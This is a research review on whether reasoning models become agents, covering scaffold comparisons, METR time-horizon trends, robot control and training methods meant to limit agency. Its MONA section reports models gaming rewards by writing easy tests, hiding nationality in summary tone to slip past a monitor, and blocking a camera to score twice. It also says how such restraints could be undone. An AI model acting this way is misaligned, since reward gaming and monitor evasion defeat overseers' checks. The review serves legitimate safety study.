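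METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having o1-preview choose from several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in METR's ordinary scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests they brought out something particular to o1-preview. METR had only two weeks with the first of the models and less than a week with the released version of o1-preview. METR found that few of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits, and expected more computing power or a little further training to improve the results.

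In some versions of the adapted scaffold, the o1 models only advised other models, which may have supplied the skill with tools that o1 lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a modest point of comparison by today's standards. METR showed that a reasoning model could catch up with the agents of 2024, which could not do anything close to a week of a programmer's work.

### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds since then

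With newer models, elaborate scaffolds have made much less difference to software work. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial scaffolds with METR's own. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. In ReAct, the simple alternative, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon with each scaffold, then recalculated the estimates on many random resamplings of the data. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was significant.

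In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, also called harnesses. As a control that earlier comparisons lacked, they repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest repairs, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 in every run, whichever scaffold it used. One of the scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and does nothing to manage its memory.

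There were exceptions. OpenCode, another of the scaffolds, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports similar results for three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) gives a rough rule that each addition to a scaffold helps less than the one before. It also reports an experiment in which Lin and colleagues measured what each part of an automatically improved scaffold contributed. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while the new instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3.

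Results are less uniform outside coding. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The gap was 28 points excluding runs affected by a software fault, or 14 points if those runs count as failures. Different web tools in the simplest scaffold may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help most when the model is not already thinking at length.

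Scaffolds still matter despite the small differences in coding. Each of these comparisons is between two scaffolds, and a model without one cannot run a test or edit a file. The results show that a very short program now provides most of what a strong model needs to act. This supports steps 2 and 3 of the argument, at least for models that already have agentic training.

### Language models driving robots

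Robots offer a different test, because developers have trained language models far more on text and code than on controlling limbs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) gives models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models work inside scaffolds built for coding agents. For each of ten tasks, a model practises five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details.

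OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation attempt. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models did best on tasks where the main difficulty was working out what to do, and worst on tasks where it was handling an awkward object.

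Progress on real robots has also been fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

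How much of this comes from the model depends on what the scaffold does for it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different kinds of controls. When models controlled a robot arm's movements directly, the best one completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, and no model could get the humanoid to stand up. Models did much better when they gave high-level commands to a separate neural network already trained to move the robot. On tasks that the arm's network could do alone, adding even the best language models as supervisors made the results slightly worse. If a ready-made controller was keeping the robot upright, the perfect walking scores in November would therefore be weak evidence of the language models' own ability.

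Scaffolds also supply memory. In tests described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model with a full scaffold put a block in a box in all four layouts. When researchers removed the record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down, much as AutoGPT had repeated its searches. Four trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the failures suggest that the record helped the model avoid repeating actions that hadn't worked.

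### What would explain the gains

A scaffold might improve a model's results by bringing out ability the model already has. It might instead supply ability the model lacks, such as memory or a walking controller. Or the model might do well because its developer trained it as an agent, in which case the scaffold lets it use that training. Only the first explanation would mean that agency is latent in a model trained to reason.

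The o1-preview test is the best evidence that the ability is already present, and the robot controllers are the clearest case of a scaffold supplying it. Several findings suggest that it comes from agentic training. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Newer models also do much better within a single scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that SWE-agent with added tools rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Better reasoning could account for part of that rise, since Anthropic changed more than one thing between the two models.

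A model can also be trained to do work that used to require a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a new model to imitate an older one working with its scaffold. When the scaffold was simple enough, a new model of the same size could match the older model and scaffold together. This may be why elaborate coding scaffolds now add so little. Most of Liu and Han's models failed about half of the 45 hardest repairs and still gained nothing consistent from a more elaborate scaffold, so tasks having become too easy cannot be the whole reason.

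To tell the explanations apart, a developer could make two copies of one pretrained model and give both the same reasoning training. One copy would then get agentic training, and the other an equal amount of extra reasoning training. The developer would test both on long tasks, with repeated runs in a minimal scaffold and an elaborate one. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the copy that had only reasoning training.

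| Explanation | In a minimal scaffold | In an elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| The model already has the ability | Close to the agent-trained copy, perhaps after small changes to how it receives tool results | Little further gain |
| The scaffold supplies the ability | Far behind | Much closer, until researchers remove the part that helps |
| Agentic training supplies the ability | Far behind | Still far behind |

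Another check would be to put a weaker model in the elaborate scaffold. If it gained as much as the stronger model did, the gain would probably come from the scaffold.

None of the scaffold comparisons above includes such a pair of copies. Their strongest models, including every leading model in the humanoid test, are sold as agents, so these models' success cannot show what reasoning training alone would produce. The proposed experiment would also need care with its pretraining data, because the internet now contains many records of agents at work, and a model could learn a good deal about acting from them before either kind of reinforcement learning began.

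Until someone tests step 4 directly, o1-preview is the closest case available. A developer who copied that case would have a model that looked clumsy in the first scaffold tried but caught up with other agents of its time after a few days of adjustment. It is unknown whether the same would happen on tasks that take a working week, because they leave far more room for unrepaired errors than the tasks METR used in 2024.

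## What has lengthened the tasks AI can complete

The tasks AI agents can complete have grown from minutes to days in length since METR tested o1-preview in 2024. A developer who left out agentic training would withhold a great deal of this ability if that training caused most of the growth, but much less if reasoning training or larger networks did.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, from picking out a script among four file names (3 seconds) to making a trading simulator run 30 times faster (8 hours). Software professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and an attempt counted as a success only if it reached a score set to represent human performance. For each model, the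 researchers fitted the curve that defines the time horizon, in which b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 60-minute horizon and b = 0.8 should complete about 75% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 11 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

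Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is between three and four working days, so news reports of a full working week slightly overstated it.

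The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models. The first and last estimates come from different sets of tasks than the rest.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
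| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

Estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because few tasks in the collection were still hard enough to test the model. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

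The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on the new ones.

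### Why better reasoning alone lengthens tasks

A model that corrects none of its errors finishes a task of n steps with probability p^n, where p is its chance of getting each step right and errors are independent. The length the model completes half the time is the n for which p^n = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error fails the task, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of n = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles n.

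If each minute of human work counts as one step, a one-hour horizon requires 98.85% accuracy per step, and a 27-hour horizon requires 99.96%. On a test of single steps, that whole advance would raise the score by only about one percentage point. The formula applies to both lines of a proof and commands to a computer. Training a model only to reason more accurately could therefore lengthen the tasks it completes as an agent, as long as the extra accuracy carried over to choosing actions.

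*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and then tests how well models carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. Every turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the trials were still free of mistakes even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study. Larger models completed more turns without a mistake, even though the smaller ones already knew how to do a single step.

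Carrying out a plan is thus partly a separate skill from making one, which is evidence against treating planning skill as latent agency. But reasoning improves execution too. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps models could carry out in a single turn. Without reasoning in writing first, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same pretrained network, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

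Sinha and colleagues consider success on this exercise necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The model never has to choose a tool or deal with a surprise, and it gets no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake.

### Where independence fails

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, it has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. An agent's 80% horizon would be about h/3, and its 99% horizon about h/69. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, a more useful figure than the half-life for someone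 deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

The real 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found them to be a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. By 2026, Ord had concluded that agents' failure rate is probably not constant, and that it falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve cannot support this second conclusion either. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and it fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on the easy ones and 2 per hour on the hard ones. Its average success rate is 52% on one-hour tasks, 42% on two-hour tasks and 34% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 52% at one hour would mean 27% at two hours and 7% at four. The agent's failure rate never changes during a task, but its average success falls more slowly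 because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently by chance, about 60% of model-task pairs would have the same result on every attempt. Fithian found that 83% did. Zhao compared how often one attempt succeeds with how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. For five leading models in METR's original data, the comparison suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, though it could also mean that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. With the January 2026 data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

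The running-total exercise does this, and the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long, correct record, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to answer correctly. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each turn.

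Reasoning training may also help agents recover from their own errors. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent built on o1, OpenAI's successor to o1-preview. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. However, o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the results suggest that a model can learn to stop repeating its mistakes with little or no practice as an agent.

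### Scale or reinforcement learning

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the length of tasks AI could complete grew about a hundredfold in four years, doubling about every seven months. The kinds of reasoning and agentic training companies now use played almost no part in this growth, so most of it must have come from larger networks, more data and alignment training.

Growth then nearly stopped. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of 5 minutes, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4, a difference well within the margin of error. Eleven months later, o3 reached two hours. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning caused the jump, but OpenAI had trained o3 both to reason and to use tools, so it is unclear which kind of training mattered more. OpenAI had also designed GPT-4o to be cheap and fast, so the pause is weak evidence that scale had stopped helping. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to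 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, which makes the jump look larger than it was.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses also suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. If so, training with tools, or training on tasks like those in the tests, explains part of the speed-up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a change reliably.

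Judgement has improved less than coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's November update failed to design useful evaluations for METR and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Software cannot check the answers to either task. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves, although agents were then improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Larger networks should improve judgement along with everything else, so the present gap is easier to explain if much of the recent growth in task length came from rewarding answers that software can check.

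Some of the growth may therefore not carry over to ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading because most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Differences in how people define and time a task could account for some of the gap. When METR timed repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

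Scaffolds probably explain little of the recent growth. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, o3's horizon on the new tasks was 119 minutes instead of 116. Differences between scaffolds were also small in recent coding comparisons, although weaker models once depended heavily on scaffolds.

### Models that answer without written reasoning

In June 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in text before they answered. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Frontier models' horizons had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

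The time horizons METR measures have grown about twice as fast, and the two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out.

The 540-fold difference between three minutes and 27 hours is not a sound measure of the gain from reasoning training. The Redwood tests consist largely of questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas METR's long tasks are software projects. Claude Opus 4.7 also estimated many of the human times. Ward and colleagues treat three minutes as a lower bound because a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately.

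Models can also reason in writing without reasoning training. GPT-4 could work through a problem in text when a user asked it to, long before companies trained models on their reasoning. Agentic training also produces models that write out their thinking as they work. So the Redwood estimate suggests that larger networks alone improve slowly, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from reasoning training and how much from agentic training.

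### Comparing reasoning training with agentic training

Open-weight models offer a more direct comparison. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a pretrained network and differ mainly in reasoning training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 to work as an agent but released it without extended reasoning. The table shows how many steps each model completed in one turn of Sinha and colleagues' exercise. The last cell is for models with both reasoning and agent training. No open-weight model in the study is a good match for it, so it contains two closed models.

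| | Little agentic training | Substantial agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| **No extended reasoning** | DeepSeek-V3: fewer than 4 | Kimi K2: no more than 6 |
| **Trained to reason at length** | DeepSeek-R1: more than 100 | Claude Sonnet 4: 432; GPT-5: 2,176 |

The two DeepSeek models are the best pair to compare, and the difference between them is large. Part of the difference arises because DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately in the test. Models of this kind completed more steps when Sinha and colleagues let them write out their working.

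Agentic training seems to have done little for Kimi K2, but the exercise could hardly have shown a benefit, because it involves no tools and agentic training mainly provides practice with tools. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 also have different pretrained networks, and the closed models may differ from DeepSeek-R1 in size, data and much else. The table is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps a model carry out long plans, but very poor evidence about what agentic training adds.

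### How much growth restraint could have prevented

A rough calculation can bound how much reinforcement learning contributed. The horizon grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 27 hours in 44 months, a 460-fold increase, or almost nine doublings. If larger networks and better data had continued to double the horizon every seven months, they would account for about six of those doublings and reinforcement learning for fewer than three. If they had doubled it only once a year, as in the Redwood estimate, they would account for between three and four and reinforcement learning for about five.

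Agentic training accounts for only part of the remaining growth, because reasoning training also makes each step more reliable and seems to help models recover from errors. Suppose agentic training's share is between a third and a half, a guess that no experiment has tested. Without it, there would have been 1 to 2.5 fewer doublings, and the best models would now have horizons of roughly 4 to 15 hours instead of 27. At the recent pace of growth, that is a delay of three to ten months, or longer if progress without agentic training were also slower.

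The true figure could lie well outside that range. If strong reasoners need only a good scaffold and a few days of adjustment, as o1-preview did, leaving out agentic training might have prevented almost none of the growth. If agentic training accounts for all of reinforcement learning's share, and larger networks contributed only one doubling a year, today's best horizon without agentic training would be about 40 minutes. The second case is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek pair or with o1's lower rate of repeated mistakes. The evidence against the first is weaker, because no one has published a test of a recent model without agentic training on tasks that take a person several days.

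## Training choices that could produce strong reasoners and weak agents

A developer who wanted a strong reasoner that was bad at acting on its own could choose from about half a dozen training methods. Researchers have tested few of them as ways to limit agency. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to remove something else, such as knowledge of dangerous biology or a habit of cheating.

### Leaving out agentic training

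The simplest choice is to train the model on reasoning but not on tool use. The model would never practise with a command line, a browser or a simulated customer, so it should be worse at choosing tools, reading their results and recovering when a tool fails.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes the most direct test so far. Yandex trained a model from scratch, including a late stage of hard mathematics and programming problems. In early experiments, this stage contained no records of tool use. Yandex then gave its model and a Chinese model from the Qwen family the same short agentic fine-tuning. Its own model did much worse on most agent tasks, and the gap narrowed only when Yandex added tool-use records to the earlier training. Yandex also compared versions of its model pretrained with and without such records. After identical fine-tuning,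 the version pretrained with them improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and reached a higher level.

This is evidence that good reasoning does not by itself make a model a good agent, even after a little agentic training. But Yandex published no scores for either comparison, and its model is small, using about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. A frontier model might need less agentic training.

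Another of Yandex's results seems to point the other way. The model's success rate on SWE-bench repairs rose from 31.0% before the final reasoning stage to 54.2% after it, with the same fine-tuning both times. But by then the stage also included records of agents using tools, so the gain can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

Leaving out agentic training might weaken a model's reasoning somewhat. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that training on records of software work also raised scores on two science tests, GPQA and SciBench. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on household chores in a text game, with no mathematics or science. One form of reinforcement learning produced the best scores of any version tested, 87.7% on a mathematics test and 53.4% on GPQA, but training the model to imitate recorded play lowered its GPQA score by 6.9 points. In *Understanding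 by Reconstruction* (2026), a small Llama model trained on reconstructed records of how programs were written matched or slightly beat its baselines on general reasoning. The benefit to reasoning looks modest and depends on the method. A developer could perhaps get the same benefit from extra reasoning training.

### Filtering the data

A model can learn how agents act from records of them in its pretraining data, so a developer could use software to filter out logs of commands and their results, along with manuals for agent tools.

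The nearest large test of this idea concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Their stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such biology, scoring at chance level in one format, with no visible loss in other subjects. They also substantially resisted learning this material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

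In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, and token filtering only slightly reduced performance in related areas of biology.

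Neither team tried to filter out agency, and a skill is probably harder to remove than a set of facts. Facts about a virus appear in relatively few documents and come with distinctive words. Car-repair forums, laboratory notebooks and detective stories can all teach a model to try something, look at the result and try again, but they share no distinctive words that a filter could search for. Yandex converts ordinary multistep text into records of tool use, which is possible only because such text already contains much of the structure of an agent's work. A filter strict enough to remove all such text would also remove much of what teaches a model to reason.

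Researchers who study data filtering have similar doubts. Rathi and Radford note that their filter uses medical knowledge as a proxy for medical ability, so text that builds the ability without mentioning medicine may not be removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, since models trained on data with toxic text filtered out can still produce it.

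Deleting the obvious parts of an agent's record may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on records of misbehaving agents, then repeated the training with the harmful actions removed. The models misbehaved just as often, apparently because the tendency was spread through the rest of each record. The experiment tested a disposition rather than a skill, but a filter that removed only an agent's commands could fail in the same way.

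A filtered model can also use whatever its prompt contains. O'Brien's models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Scaffolds already put tool instructions in the prompt, so a model that had never read about those tools could still find out how to call them.

### Changing what training rewards

Agentic training usually rewards a final outcome, which lets a model discover any sequence of actions that leads there. A developer who scores each step instead, hoping for a less independent agent, may get a more independent one, because the model can learn from the scores which of its actions helped. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems and on games in which software scored every move. Of four training set-ups, this one gave the best results on household tasks and simulated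 online shopping, neither of which was part of the training.

Scoring each step does not prevent long schemes either, if training adds up the scores. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With invented figures, any correct tests score 0.9, whether they are thorough or trivially easy. The program then scores 0.4 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the easy ones. The total is 1.3 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests.

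Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the step scores and got rid of the adding up. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

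r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what it leads to. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model takes one step, such as writing the tests.
2. The overseer scores that step.
3. Training makes high-scoring steps more likely, and credits each step only with its own score.
4. The model takes the next step, and the overseer scores that one separately.

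In the example, easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, so training does not favor the easy ones. The model can still carry out a long plan, but training teaches it only plans whose steps look good to the overseer.

Farquhar's team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests and then a program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, and its programs passed them but did badly on hidden ones. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on the hidden tests.

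In a second experiment, the same model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The third experiment used a grid world, where an ordinary agent learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice. A MONA agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended.

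These results show that MONA can prevent schemes that need several steps, but not that it makes a model a weaker agent, and both language-model experiments lasted only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues do expect some loss of performance, because a MONA model will not learn excellent strategies that look wrong to people beforehand. Their example is a move by AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. In January 2025, before agents could work for days, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

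MONA could suit a developer who wants to keep strong reasoning, because a step ends only when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. A chain of thought that ends in one answer is a single step, however long it is, so reasoning training could continue as before. But MONA does not prevent cheating within a step, such as writing a false proof that fools a checker.

The overseer must also judge actions before seeing their results. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the model again smuggled nationality information. Consequence-invariant training places a similar restriction on Scientist AI, but on its forecasts rather than its actions.

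### Limiting memory

A developer could train a model to treat every session as its first and give it no practice at keeping notes for later sessions. This should make projects that last several days much harder for the model. It would not reduce performance on problems that fit into one session, but the model would be considerably worse at a proof that takes a week.

Researchers seem not to have tested limits on persistent memory as a restraint on agency. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) comes closest, finding that persistent memory made agents more useful but could also weaken earlier training to forget certain facts. Such limits would be easy to get around, since a scaffold can save notes to a file and paste them into the next session. Shortening the model's reasoning would be harder to undo, but it would damage the ability the proposal is meant to preserve. When Yandex limited its mathematical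 training data to solutions under 8,000 tokens, performance fell substantially.

### Removing an ability afterwards

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model worse at chosen material and is meant to preserve its other abilities. On its own, it tends to hide an ability rather than remove it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning reverse the effects of current methods.

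It proposes a remedy based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The developer first applies unlearning, then copies the model, partly scrambles the copy's parameters with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned original. The copy learns the original's outward behaviour but not its hidden ability. At the method's strongest setting, the ability was as hard to restore as in a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining would take. The tests covered language, arithmetic and knowledge relevant to weapons.

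In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), models that had unlearned certain facts scored almost as well as the originals, without any retraining, once they could use tools to look things up. Unlearning agency poses a different problem, because it is hard to find examples of acting that contain little reasoning. An agent's record of a software repair consists largely of reading code, diagnosing the fault and checking the fix. A model that unlearned all that would probably be worse at programming in chat too.

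The table compares the choices. The entries on cost are judgements where nobody has measured it.

| Choice | What researchers tested it on | Likely cost in reasoning | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out agentic training | Agency, in a small model | Small | Agentic fine-tuning |
| Filtering out agents' records | Biology and medicine only | Small for agent logs, large for all multistep text | Instructions in the prompt, or extensive retraining |
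| Rewarding steps | Agency, which improved | None apparent | Further training on outcomes |
| MONA | Cheating over several steps | Small if each answer is one step | Further training on outcomes |
| Limiting memory | Recall of unlearned facts | Large for long projects | Notes kept by the scaffold |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Language, arithmetic and weapons-related knowledge | Unknown for agency | Retraining; search tools, for facts |

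### How cheaply agency returns

Anyone who holds a model's parameters can give it the agentic training that its developer left out. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this takes very little data. The researchers collected 78 requests, 60 from working developers and researchers and 18 based on changes to popular software projects. Four doctoral students worked through each request with OpenAI's GPT-5, which could use tools, and kept trying until they succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, on the 78 resulting records. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks in software and research, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 10,000 records from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%.

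The records averaged 42,400 tokens each and totaled about 3.3 million, roughly one-ninetieth of the text O'Brien's team used to try to retrain its filtered models.

The gain was much smaller on seven other measures of tool use, programming and scientific computing, where the model's average rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. The training requests came from the same two fields as AgencyBench, and the paper's sample request, a Gomoku game built in five stages, closely matches one of the ten test tasks. Some of the improvement on AgencyBench may therefore reflect familiarity with that kind of task.

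More importantly, GLM-4.5 was already an agent. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model designed for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, with a 90.6% success rate at calling tools. Their experiment shows that a few good examples can improve an existing agent, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do the same for a model that has never used a tool.

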